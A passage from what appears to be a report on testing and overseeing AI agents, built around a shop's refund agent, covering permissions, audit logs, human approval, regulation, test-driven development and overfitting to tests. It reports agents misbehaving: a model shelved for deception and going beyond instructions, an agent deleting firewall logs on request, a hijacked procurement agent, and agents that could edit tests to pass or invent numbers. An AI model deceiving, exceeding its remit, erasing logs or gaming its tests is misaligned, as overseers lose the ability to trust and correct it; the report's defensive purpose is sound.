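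2. A central registry lists every approved agent, its role and the person or department responsible for it. The payment service rejects any key that isn't on the list. Staff regularly compare the registry with the agents that are actually running, so that an agent left over from last year's pilot doesn't keep its access.
3. Each agent has the minimum permissions for its job. The support agent can read the orders on the open ticket and request a refund, but can't pay one. The payment agent can return up to $100 per order to the original card. An agent working for an employee gets no more access than the employee has.
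4. Credentials expire. For this payment, the system issues one that covers $64 on the kettle order and lasts ten minutes. A thief who finds it the next day can't use it, unlike the forgotten token that let an agent delete PocketOS's data.
5. The system records delegation. The entry shows that the support agent, working on Mr Okafor's ticket, authorised the payment agent to make this refund, and when that authority ends. The payment agent can't pass the authority on.
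6. Neither agent can change its own rights. If the refund should be $140, the agents can ask a person to approve it but can't raise the limit themselves.

The payment service checks the request against these rules when it arrives, because a check made only when the agent starts could allow something the shop has since forbidden.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an imaginary company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a trusted program misuses its authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it. The logs look normal because the requests come from the approved agent.

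Narrow permissions would have limited that attack, and a person who had to approve each contract change might have caught it, but a unique identity would not have stopped it. The shop still needs its evals, because an $80 refund for the toaster could pass every check above.

IMDA gives the example of Terminal 3, a data privacy company that uses an agent for its monthly payroll and tightly limits the payments. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential for that month only. It specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expenses and the most the company will transfer. Secure hardware holds the salaries and bank details, so the agent sees only reference codes. The hardware also blocks and records any action outside the credential.

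This keeps salaries out of the agent's conversation, where an attacker might otherwise extract them. Pay could still be wrong. The maximum transfer is the total of base salaries plus a margin, so the agent could approve a false expense claim that stayed under the limits.

Many companies can't yet easily set up all six controls. IMDA notes that existing systems usually have fixed permissions and assume a single user. These systems work poorly when one agent works for several people with different rights, or creates other agents to help it.

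### What to record, and why it is hard to read

A useful log lets somebody who wasn't there work out what the agent did, who authorised it and what happened as a result. For Mr Okafor's refund, it would contain:

- the ticket number, the time and the identities of both agents
- the versions of the model, the prompt and the refund policy
- his messages and the records that the agents looked up
- every tool call with its inputs and result, including refused calls
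- the permission or human approval behind the payment
- the payment system's own confirmation

The agents should not be able to edit any of this. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs software updates and has broad access to a company's files. A dishonest employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete one until a person has reviewed it.

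Long agent records are hard to read partly because they repeat themselves. At each step, the harness usually sends the model the whole conversation so far. If the log stores all of that every time, a run of n steps that adds w words per step produces this many words:

w × n(n + 1) / 2

One model in the BizAgentBench tests averaged 191 tool calls per run. At 500 words per step, a complete log of such a run would hold about 9.2 million words, fewer than 100,000 of them new. Storing each new entry only once would remove the repetition, but an investigator might still have to search a record as long as a novel for a single wrong order number.

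When several agents share the work, their records may also be in different places. A retrieval agent might fetch an old policy, a planning agent might rely on it, and a payment agent might then send the wrong amount. The payment agent's log would show only that it followed instructions. Putting the same ticket number on every entry lets an investigator connect the records.

The model's written reasoning can help, although IMDA warns that it may not faithfully explain what the agent did. Google and several Singapore agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance, and it often included personal details that the application didn't need. Its reasoning included two explanations: sometimes that the details were relevant, and sometimes that it had to include everything. That gave the developers something specific to fix in the prompt, but they would have to rerun the test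 after the fix to find out whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

The test incidents of 2026 showed that an organisation can record a harmful action and not notice it for weeks. IMDA therefore recommends deciding in advance what each kind of alert should trigger. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may need to halt the agent until somebody has looked at it.

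### Approving, stopping and undoing

People can override an agent before, during or after it acts. Before it acts, they can require it to get approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. IMDA suggests requiring it for permanent deletions, outgoing messages, payments and final decisions in fields such as health care, and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal.

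If the shop required human approval for all 1,000 of its daily refund requests, and each review took a minute, people would spend almost 17 hours a day on reviews. Requiring approval only for refunds above a certain amount would be more practical.

The request for approval should be short and make the risk clear. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complicated commands in plain language, for example that a command will copy a database without changing it. But an agent that writes the explanation itself may get it wrong, just as Replit's agent was wrong about recovery. The shop's approval screen should therefore take the amount, the order and the card from the payment system, not from the agent's summary. IMDA recommends refusing the request if nobody is available to approve it.

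A person needs a control outside the conversation to interrupt a working agent, such as a button that cancels its credentials, because a message telling it to stop is just another instruction. The team should also plan for an interruption halfway through a job. If the payment has gone through but the confirmation hasn't, somebody has to tell Mr Okafor, or he may ask for his money again.

Rollback can mean restoring data or restoring an earlier version of the agent. A team that keeps old prompts and settings can quickly return to a version that worked, but this won't recover money the new version has sent. That is why both guides recommend that organisations consider how reversible an action is before they let an agent take it.

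Dayos, a software company in IMDA's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests this way. It scored each type of request by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check the work.

| Requests | Share | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Password resets, access requests, status questions | 60% | Act alone, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
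| Faulty connections, changes to accounting categories | 30% | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| Security changes, releases to live systems | 10% | Nothing |

The scheme is sensible, but Dayos is too confident when it describes everything in the first group as reversible without lasting damage. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, Dayos can reset it again, but it can't take back any files the impostor copies before an audit two weeks later.

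Finally, an agent can stop by itself. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want uncertain agents to stop and pass the problem to a person. This depends partly on the model detecting its own uncertainty, and the same agencies warn that training doesn't usually teach models to detect when a question is beyond their knowledge. Ordinary software can catch some of these cases, for example by stopping a refund if the order lookup fails or the amount doesn't match the price.

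### When people approve by habit

Approval is only useful if the person giving it pays attention. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has been reliable in the past. A more reliable agent can therefore make its supervisor less attentive. For example, somebody who has approved 400 correct refunds in a row has little reason to read the next one closely.

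IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change the agent's proposals, how quickly they respond, and which reviewers' decisions differ greatly from their colleagues'. It gives no measurements of how common automation bias is among people who supervise agents, or of how well these signs detect it.

A low rejection rate is ambiguous, because a perfect reviewer would also reject only 1% of requests if the agent were right 99% of the time. The shop could run an eval of the reviewer by adding some requests that it knows are wrong, such as a refund for the toaster, and blocking those payments whatever the reviewer decides. If the reviewer approves 8 of 20 bad requests, the approval step is clearly weak, although with so few cases the true miss rate could be from about 22% to 61%.

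Asking people for approval less often also helps. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, found that its programmers needed relief from constant approval requests when they used coding agents. It let them run the agents in sandboxes, where some commands no longer needed permission. With fewer requests, people should be able to give the important ones more attention, although GovTech doesn't report whether they caught more mistakes.

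### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

Evaluation becomes more important after release because it helps an organisation decide how much freedom to give the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend starting with limited access, then using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or remove it. IMDA suggests limiting who uses the agent at first, or which tools or systems it can reach.

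In October 2025, GovTech gave two coding agents only to its own employees, for use on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. During that phase, it built central logging and a controlled way to reach approved tools, and tested the protections with simulated attacks. It then began extending access to other government agencies, with outside contractors to follow.

Neither guide sets a pass mark for moving to the next stage, so the refund team would have to choose its own. Suppose the agent first drafts refunds for people to pay, and the team finds no wrong amounts in a random sample of 500 drafts. With 95% confidence, the error rate is below about 0.6% (1 − 0.05^(1/500)), or six wrong refunds in 1,000. If the shop then lets the agent pay up to $20 by itself, those six would cost at most $120. With a limit of $100, they could cost $600. The same test result may therefore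 be good enough for one level of autonomy but not the next.

The team must count errors in the agent's drafts, not in the refunds people pay. Otherwise, reviewers who catch the agent's errors will make it look ready to work without them. The results may also stop applying once the agent pays automatically, because fraudsters will then have more reason to look for messages that fool it. Each new permission changes the system slightly, so the team should rerun its tests and start with a small share of customers.

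Withdrawing autonomy should take much less evidence than granting it. One refund to somebody who failed the identity check is enough reason to bring back human approval while the team investigates, even if the average score is still high.

Changes to the agent need evaluation too. IMDA recommends a full review for a new model but allows a lighter one for minor changes such as prompt refinements. That distinction is risky, since a single line added to Claude Code's prompt lowered a test score by 3%. A prompt change may not need a full review, but it should at least have to pass the regression tests.

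### Advice and law

Both guides are advisory. The Australian Signals Directorate states that its guide is not legal advice, and IMDA presents its framework as a collection of best practices that it will keep updating. A company doesn't break the law just by ignoring them, but ordinary laws, such as those on consumer rights, still apply to what its agent does.

The European Union nearly had much broader binding rules in 2026. Its AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to test them against measures chosen in advance, build in automatic logging and allow for human oversight. These rules were due to apply from 2 August, but the law firm Cooley reports that a regulation postponing them came into force on 27 July. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into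 other products. A refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway.

Some binding duties were in force in December 2026, but they are narrower:

- The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with simulated attacks. The delay did not affect the EU AI Office's power to enforce the Act from August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery. This duty covers the model, not a shop's agent.
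- The EU's data protection law restricts decisions made entirely by software when they have serious effects on people, and in many such cases gives them a right to human review. It could apply to an agent that rejects loan applications, but probably not to one that refuses a $64 refund.

Colorado's AI Act and New York's law on the most advanced models are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. California's governor has also signed a law on automated discipline and dismissal (Hale, 2026, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*). New California laws normally take effect on 1 January.

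*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains that the California law bans employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely mainly on software, a person must corroborate its output. Automation bias could weaken this protection, because a manager who confirms every recommendation within seconds adds little to the software's decision.

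On 8 May 2026 China issued its own policy on agents, which Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes as guidelines. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, users should keep the final say over what agents do, and some decisions should belong to users alone. Under the policy, regulators are also to introduce measures such as registration, testing and product recalls in sensitive sectors. Companies' duties will therefore depend on the rules those regulators write.

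## Whether testing first makes the result more reliable

The official guides and the methods from Anthropic and OpenAI base the order of their safeguards on judgement and experience. Researchers have more evidence about human programmers, because they have studied test-driven development for over twenty years. But in many of these studies, the programmers who did not test first also tested less, so it is hard to tell whether the order matters.

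### Test-first teams at Microsoft and IBM

The best-known industrial study, from 2008, covers three teams at Microsoft and one at IBM. In Microsoft's *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths*, the researcher Nagappan says he and his colleagues compared Microsoft teams that used test-driven development with teams that didn't, choosing projects under the same senior manager. They measured defect density before release, which is the number of defects relative to the amount of code. Allan Kelly, who writes about software development, reproduces the results for each team.

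| Test-driven team | Defect density compared with a similar team |
|---|---|
| IBM, device drivers | 39% lower |
| Microsoft Windows | 62% lower |
| Microsoft MSN | 76% lower |
| Microsoft Visual Studio | 91% lower |

The teams put the cost at 15% to 35% more initial development time, which is a subjective estimate.

These are large differences, but nobody assigned the teams to a method at random. A team that takes up a demanding practice may also be more careful in other ways. Maximilien and Williams reported about 50% fewer defects in an IBM system than in a comparable one, but their comparison has a similar problem. The programmers of the older system had tested it in an ad hoc way, while the new team tested both early and rigorously, so either change could explain the improvement.

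In *A Longitudinal Study of the Use of a Test-Driven Development Practice*, Sanchez, Williams and Maximilien followed an IBM team for five years and more than ten releases, and found that the improvement in quality lasted. The team wrote its tests "before or while" it wrote the code, so its success is evidence for testing early but not for always writing the tests first. Maximilien worked on all three studies, so they are less independent than they look.

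Testing first could also help indirectly, by getting people to write more tests. *A Comparative Case Study on the Impact of Test-Driven Development* (2017) compares one test-driven project with two whose programmers worked in short rounds and tested at the end of each. The tests in the test-driven project covered significantly more of the code. Three projects can't establish much, but the effect is plausible, since programmers who leave the tests until last may run out of time to write them.

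### Separating the order from the size of the steps

Test-driven development also makes people work in small steps, which might be what produces the benefit. In *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016) tried to separate the effect of small steps from the effect of testing first. They observed 39 professional programmers from two companies during five-day workshops. The programmers learned both to write tests before the code and to write them after it, then worked on up to three tasks, such as writing a program to keep score in bowling or extending one that recommends concerts.

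Software recorded what each programmer did and divided the work into cycles, each ending when all the tests passed. For each of 82 completed pieces of work, Fucci and colleagues calculated the typical length of a cycle, how much the length varied, what share of cycles began with a test, and what share were spent on refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does). They judged quality with their own acceptance tests, counting only the features the programmer had attempted.

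| Measure | Correlation with quality | Kept in the final model? |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a typical cycle | −0.27 | Yes |
| Variation in cycle length | −0.36 | Yes |
| Share of cycles that began with a test | 0.12 | No |
| Share of cycles spent on refactoring | −0.11 | Yes |

Short, regular cycles were associated with better code. The order of testing had no clear relationship with quality and almost none with productivity (a correlation of 0.03), so neither final model included it. In the quality model, shortening the cycle from about 50 minutes, the longest typical cycle, to the average of eight minutes corresponded to an increase in quality of about 14 percentage points.

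This weakens the case for testing first, but it doesn't show that order is irrelevant. If the 82 observations were independent, a correlation of 0.12 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.33. The real uncertainty is greater because the same people appear more than once. The effect of order could be about as large as that of cycle length. Few people consistently tested first, and on average only a third of cycles began with a test. The final model left almost 90% of the variation in quality unexplained.

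Two controlled experiments by Pančur and Ciglarič came closer to isolating the effect of writing tests before code. Fucci and colleagues report that both groups worked in steps of similar size, and that the experimenters found no evidence that the order affected quality or productivity. Pančur suspected that test-driven development had done well in earlier studies because the comparison groups wrote large amounts of code before testing any of it.

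Reviews of the wider literature are mixed. Fucci and colleagues summarise three, the latest from 2014, each covering between 27 and 41 studies. All three found some improvement in quality, but in one the improvement was weaker among the most rigorous studies, and in another it appeared only among the stronger studies. The third found a small benefit overall, but the test-first group did slightly worse in academic experiments where the other group also worked in short rounds.

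### What carries over to agents

The advice to work in small steps partly carries over. A developer who changes the prompt, the model and two tools at once won't know which change broke the refunds. But small steps have a cost for agents that they don't have for ordinary programs, because a small improvement is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a new prompt raises the refund agent's success rate from 70% to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about this many independent trials of each version:

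7.84 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

That is 31 runs of a 40-task suite for each version. Arize suggests a cheaper compromise. Code-based checks for things like forbidden content run on every change, a model grades a sample when an engineer proposes to merge the change, and the full suite runs before a release. The developer still gets a quick warning of obvious mistakes but has to wait to learn about small differences in quality.

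The finding about order is harder to apply, because the programmers in the workshops received all the requirements at the start and none changed. Fucci and colleagues acknowledge that writing tests first might help people discover missing requirements, an effect their study couldn't detect. Discovering missing requirements is one of Anthropic's main reasons for writing an agent's tests early, so the study isn't evidence against that reason. Also, no one in the workshops connected unfinished code to a live payment system, where testing late could cost real money.

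### An experiment on test-first agents

The closest experiment on agents is Rehan's, in which one coding agent wrote the tests and another wrote the prompt. He built four agents this way, for customer support, data analysis, computer incidents and expense claims, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role. The initial prompts passed from 0% to 90% of the visible tests, and rewriting improved all of them.

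The average hidden-test scores, 97% before the requirements changed and 78% after, leave out the failed runs. The revised support agent succeeded in two of three runs and averaged just 62.5% on the hidden tests in those two. The revised expenses agent succeeded in only one of three. Most of the failed runs passed all but one or two visible tests, but a team that needs a working agent would have to count them too.

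Some of the failures came from the tests. In two runs, the specification was ambiguous and the test-writing agent produced tests that contradicted each other. No prompt could pass them all, and fixing one behaviour broke another. Writing the tests early exposed the ambiguity, but someone still had to decide what the agent should do.

The revised agents kept most of their old abilities. On average, they passed 97% of a separate set of tests for behaviour that was supposed to stay the same. The prompt-writing agent never saw those tests during the revision. However, every agent in the experiment was built from tests, so there is nothing to compare the 97% with.

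Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of teams that write an agent's tests first with teams that write them later. A fair comparison would give both teams the same specification, model, budget and number of tests, and vary only when the tests become available. People who wrote none of the tests would then measure both teams' agents on new tasks.

It would be expensive with human teams but fairly cheap with coding agents as the builders. The hidden-test scores of Rehan's revised agents had a standard deviation of about 14 points. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point difference between the groups would take about 123 runs in each:

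2 × 7.84 × (14 / 5)² ≈ 123

At Rehan's average of $2.81 per run, all 246 runs would cost about $700, not counting the extra measurement. The result would show whether order matters for coding agents. They don't forget to write tests or run out of time the way people do, so the result might miss some of the benefit of testing first for human teams.

### How teams test agents in practice

Most of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues studied in 2025 came from teams that did little formal testing.

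| Practice | Share | Number answering |
|---|---|---|
| Have no benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected outputs | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |
| Have people check the output | 74% | 31 surveyed agents |
| Have a model judge the output | 52% | 31 surveyed agents |
| Check the output against rules in code | 42% | 31 surveyed agents |
| Let the agent take at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 surveyed agents |
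| Let the agent take fewer than 5 steps | 47% | 60 surveyed agents |

The 15 interviewed teams without a benchmark relied on user feedback, live monitoring and A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare the results. Of the other five teams, one wrote its benchmark from scratch with experts, and four built theirs from existing material such as support tickets. Some teams had good reasons for not having a benchmark. In regulated fields, collecting and labelling examples could take months, and a company whose customers all wanted different tools couldn't use one benchmark for all of them.

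These teams seem to have compensated by limiting what their agents could do. Sixteen of the 20 used workflows with main steps fixed in advance. One team's agent investigates computer faults but can only read the live system and write a report, which an engineer then acts on. A wrong report wastes the engineer's time but doesn't directly lose money, as a wrong refund would for the shop. Permissions and human review therefore did some of what advocates of testing first expect tests to do.

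The figures come from small groups that Pan and colleagues reached largely through their own networks. Even if the 20 teams had been a random sample, the true share without a benchmark could be from about 53% to 89%. The data also date from April to November 2025, and some companies now give agents more freedom. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Datadog had built about 100 agents by the time of its 2026 talk, and the three it had released to all customers ran without a person in the loop. One of them starts investigating as soon as an alert goes off. A company can't rely on a person to check each step of an agent like that, so it needs tests more.

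### Why a correlation would not settle it

If a larger survey found that teams who wrote tests early had more reliable agents, the tests might be the reason, but the same pattern could appear even if the tests had no effect.

In a hypothetical group of 100 teams, half have an easy job and half have a hard one. Easy jobs succeed 80% of the time and hard jobs 40%, whether or not the team tests early. But tests are easier to write for easy jobs, so more of the teams with easy jobs write them early.

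| | Test early | Succeed | Test later | Succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy job | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| Hard job | 10 | 4 | 40 | 16 |
| All teams | 50 | 36 (72%) | 50 | 24 (48%) |

Early testers come out 24 points ahead even though testing had no effect. A similar gap could easily appear with real agents. Pan and colleagues found that coding agents can get quick feedback because software either compiles and passes its tests or doesn't, while an insurance agent's mistake may show up only when a patient's approval is delayed. Comparing teams whose agents do similar jobs would help, but teams also differ in skill and money, which are harder to measure.

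Success could also lead teams to build evals, rather than the reverse. Claude Code and Bolt were already successful when their teams built evals, and success gives a company both the money for a test suite and a reason to protect what it has. Surveys of deployed agents also leave out projects that failed before release. If many of those projects had careful tests that showed the agent wasn't good enough, the tests were useful, but the surveys would miss that benefit.

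Testing can make a good team look worse because it uncovers more of its agent's errors. For example, a shop that checks its refunds table every night will find more wrong refunds than one that waits for complaints, so its agent will seem less reliable. A fair comparison has to measure both agents in the same way.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

Tests can also make the products customers get more reliable by stopping the release of bad ones. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

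According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), OpenAI shelved the model because of concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. The model was due in October and would have gone into ChatGPT and Codex, so OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release it.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's 3 September safety report on the previous model, already has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, for instance when its search tool is broken. So OpenAI didn't invent these criteria to deal with an awkward result. It is less clear whether OpenAI had also set a pass mark in advance. "The bar" could be a number or the judgement of senior staff who had seen the results.

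A fixed pass mark is harder to dispute when a launch date is close. Suppose the shop decides to release its refund agent only if it never skips the identity check in 300 trials. An agent that skips the check 1% of the time has about a 4.9% chance of passing. If the team excuses each failure and reruns the test, up to five runs in total, that chance rises to 22% (1 − 0.951⁵). The shop therefore has to fix the number of attempts that count as well as the pass mark.

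The decision supports testing before release, which is the easiest meaning of "first" to satisfy. It offers little evidence on whether OpenAI should have written the tests before training the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, starts with sandboxes during research, then adds alignment tests and close monitoring when employees start to use a model, and then protections for outside users. The company released GPT-6.2 the same month, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again has a section on deception. Nobody can observe what GPT-6.1 would have done to customers, so the harm the decision prevented is unknown.

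A team can test first and never use the results to block a release. Arize treats blocking as only one possible use of a score, but warns that a team whose scores never affect what it ships is just collecting metrics.

### Tuning an agent to its own tests

The longer a team works with the same tests, the less reliably their score predicts performance on other tasks. This can happen even if nobody cheats. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on a suite of 40 refund tasks, and every prompt has a 70% chance of success on every task. The prompts are equally good, but some will score higher by luck, and the best of the 20 will score about 83% on average. If the developer picks that prompt and runs it on 40 new tasks, its expected score is still 70%.

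Real changes to a prompt can be too specific as well. A developer who sees the agent refund the toaster might add "never refund toasters" to the instructions. The test would then pass, but the agent would still refund a blender that is past its 30 days.

Rehan's revised agents scored 22 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. Some of this gap may be due to luck, because the rewriting stopped as soon as a prompt passed every visible test in a single run. An agent that fails each of 50 tests 1% of the time will pass them all in one run about 60% of the time.

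Testing first makes this problem worse in one respect, since a suite that exists from the first day can influence every later decision. A team that writes its tests at the end gets one score for an agent that wasn't tuned to them, before it starts fixing the failures. But that team may write tests that accept whatever the agent already does.

The usual remedy is to hold out some tasks, which means hiding them from whoever improves the agent and using them only to measure it. If a coding agent makes the improvements, telling it not to look at those tasks isn't enough. Rehan keeps the hidden tests in storage that the prompt-writing agent can't open, and makes the visible tests read-only so that the agent can't pass them by editing them.

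The team also has to choose the held-out tasks carefully. Rehan makes one plain example of each situation visible and hides rewordings and borderline cases, such as an order exactly at the refund limit. This detects a prompt that depends on particular wording, but the visible tasks still cover every situation. The shop should hold out some whole situations too. For example, if no visible task involves a gift, a hidden one could have the recipient of a kettle ask for the refund, which under the policy must go to the buyer's card.

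A hidden test loses its value once somebody uses it to fix the agent. In live use of Rehan's method, when an agent fails a hidden test, that test joins the visible set and the prompt-writing agent tries again. The team then needs a new hidden test to replace it. Checking the score on hidden tests after every change has a similar effect, because the team will keep changes that happen to raise it. Hidden tests are better saved for important decisions, such as whether to release the agent or change its model.

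The hidden set also has to be big enough. If the agent passes 45 of 50 held-out tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. A team with only 40 tasks in total can't spare that many, so it may do better to use all 40 for development and collect new ones before release.

Rehan also checks whether the tests can detect a bad agent. Another coding agent damages the finished prompt, for instance by letting the agent skip authorisation. The visible tests are then run again, and at least one should fail. The tests for the original agents caught about 96% of the damaged prompts, but in one of three runs they passed a data-analysis agent that invented numbers. A shop could do the same check by deleting the identity rule from its prompt. If every test still passes, the suite isn't testing that rule.

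Neither check helps with a mistake in the specification, because the visible and hidden tests both come from it. If the specification leaves out delivery charges, an agent can pass every test and still refund Mr Okafor $6 too little. Arize considers it normal for a test suite to keep passing while users complain, and recommends adding the cases they complain about instead of raising the pass mark. As a final check before release, the shop could take 50 recent requests that nobody on the team has seen and have a support manager decide the right refund for each before the agent tries them.
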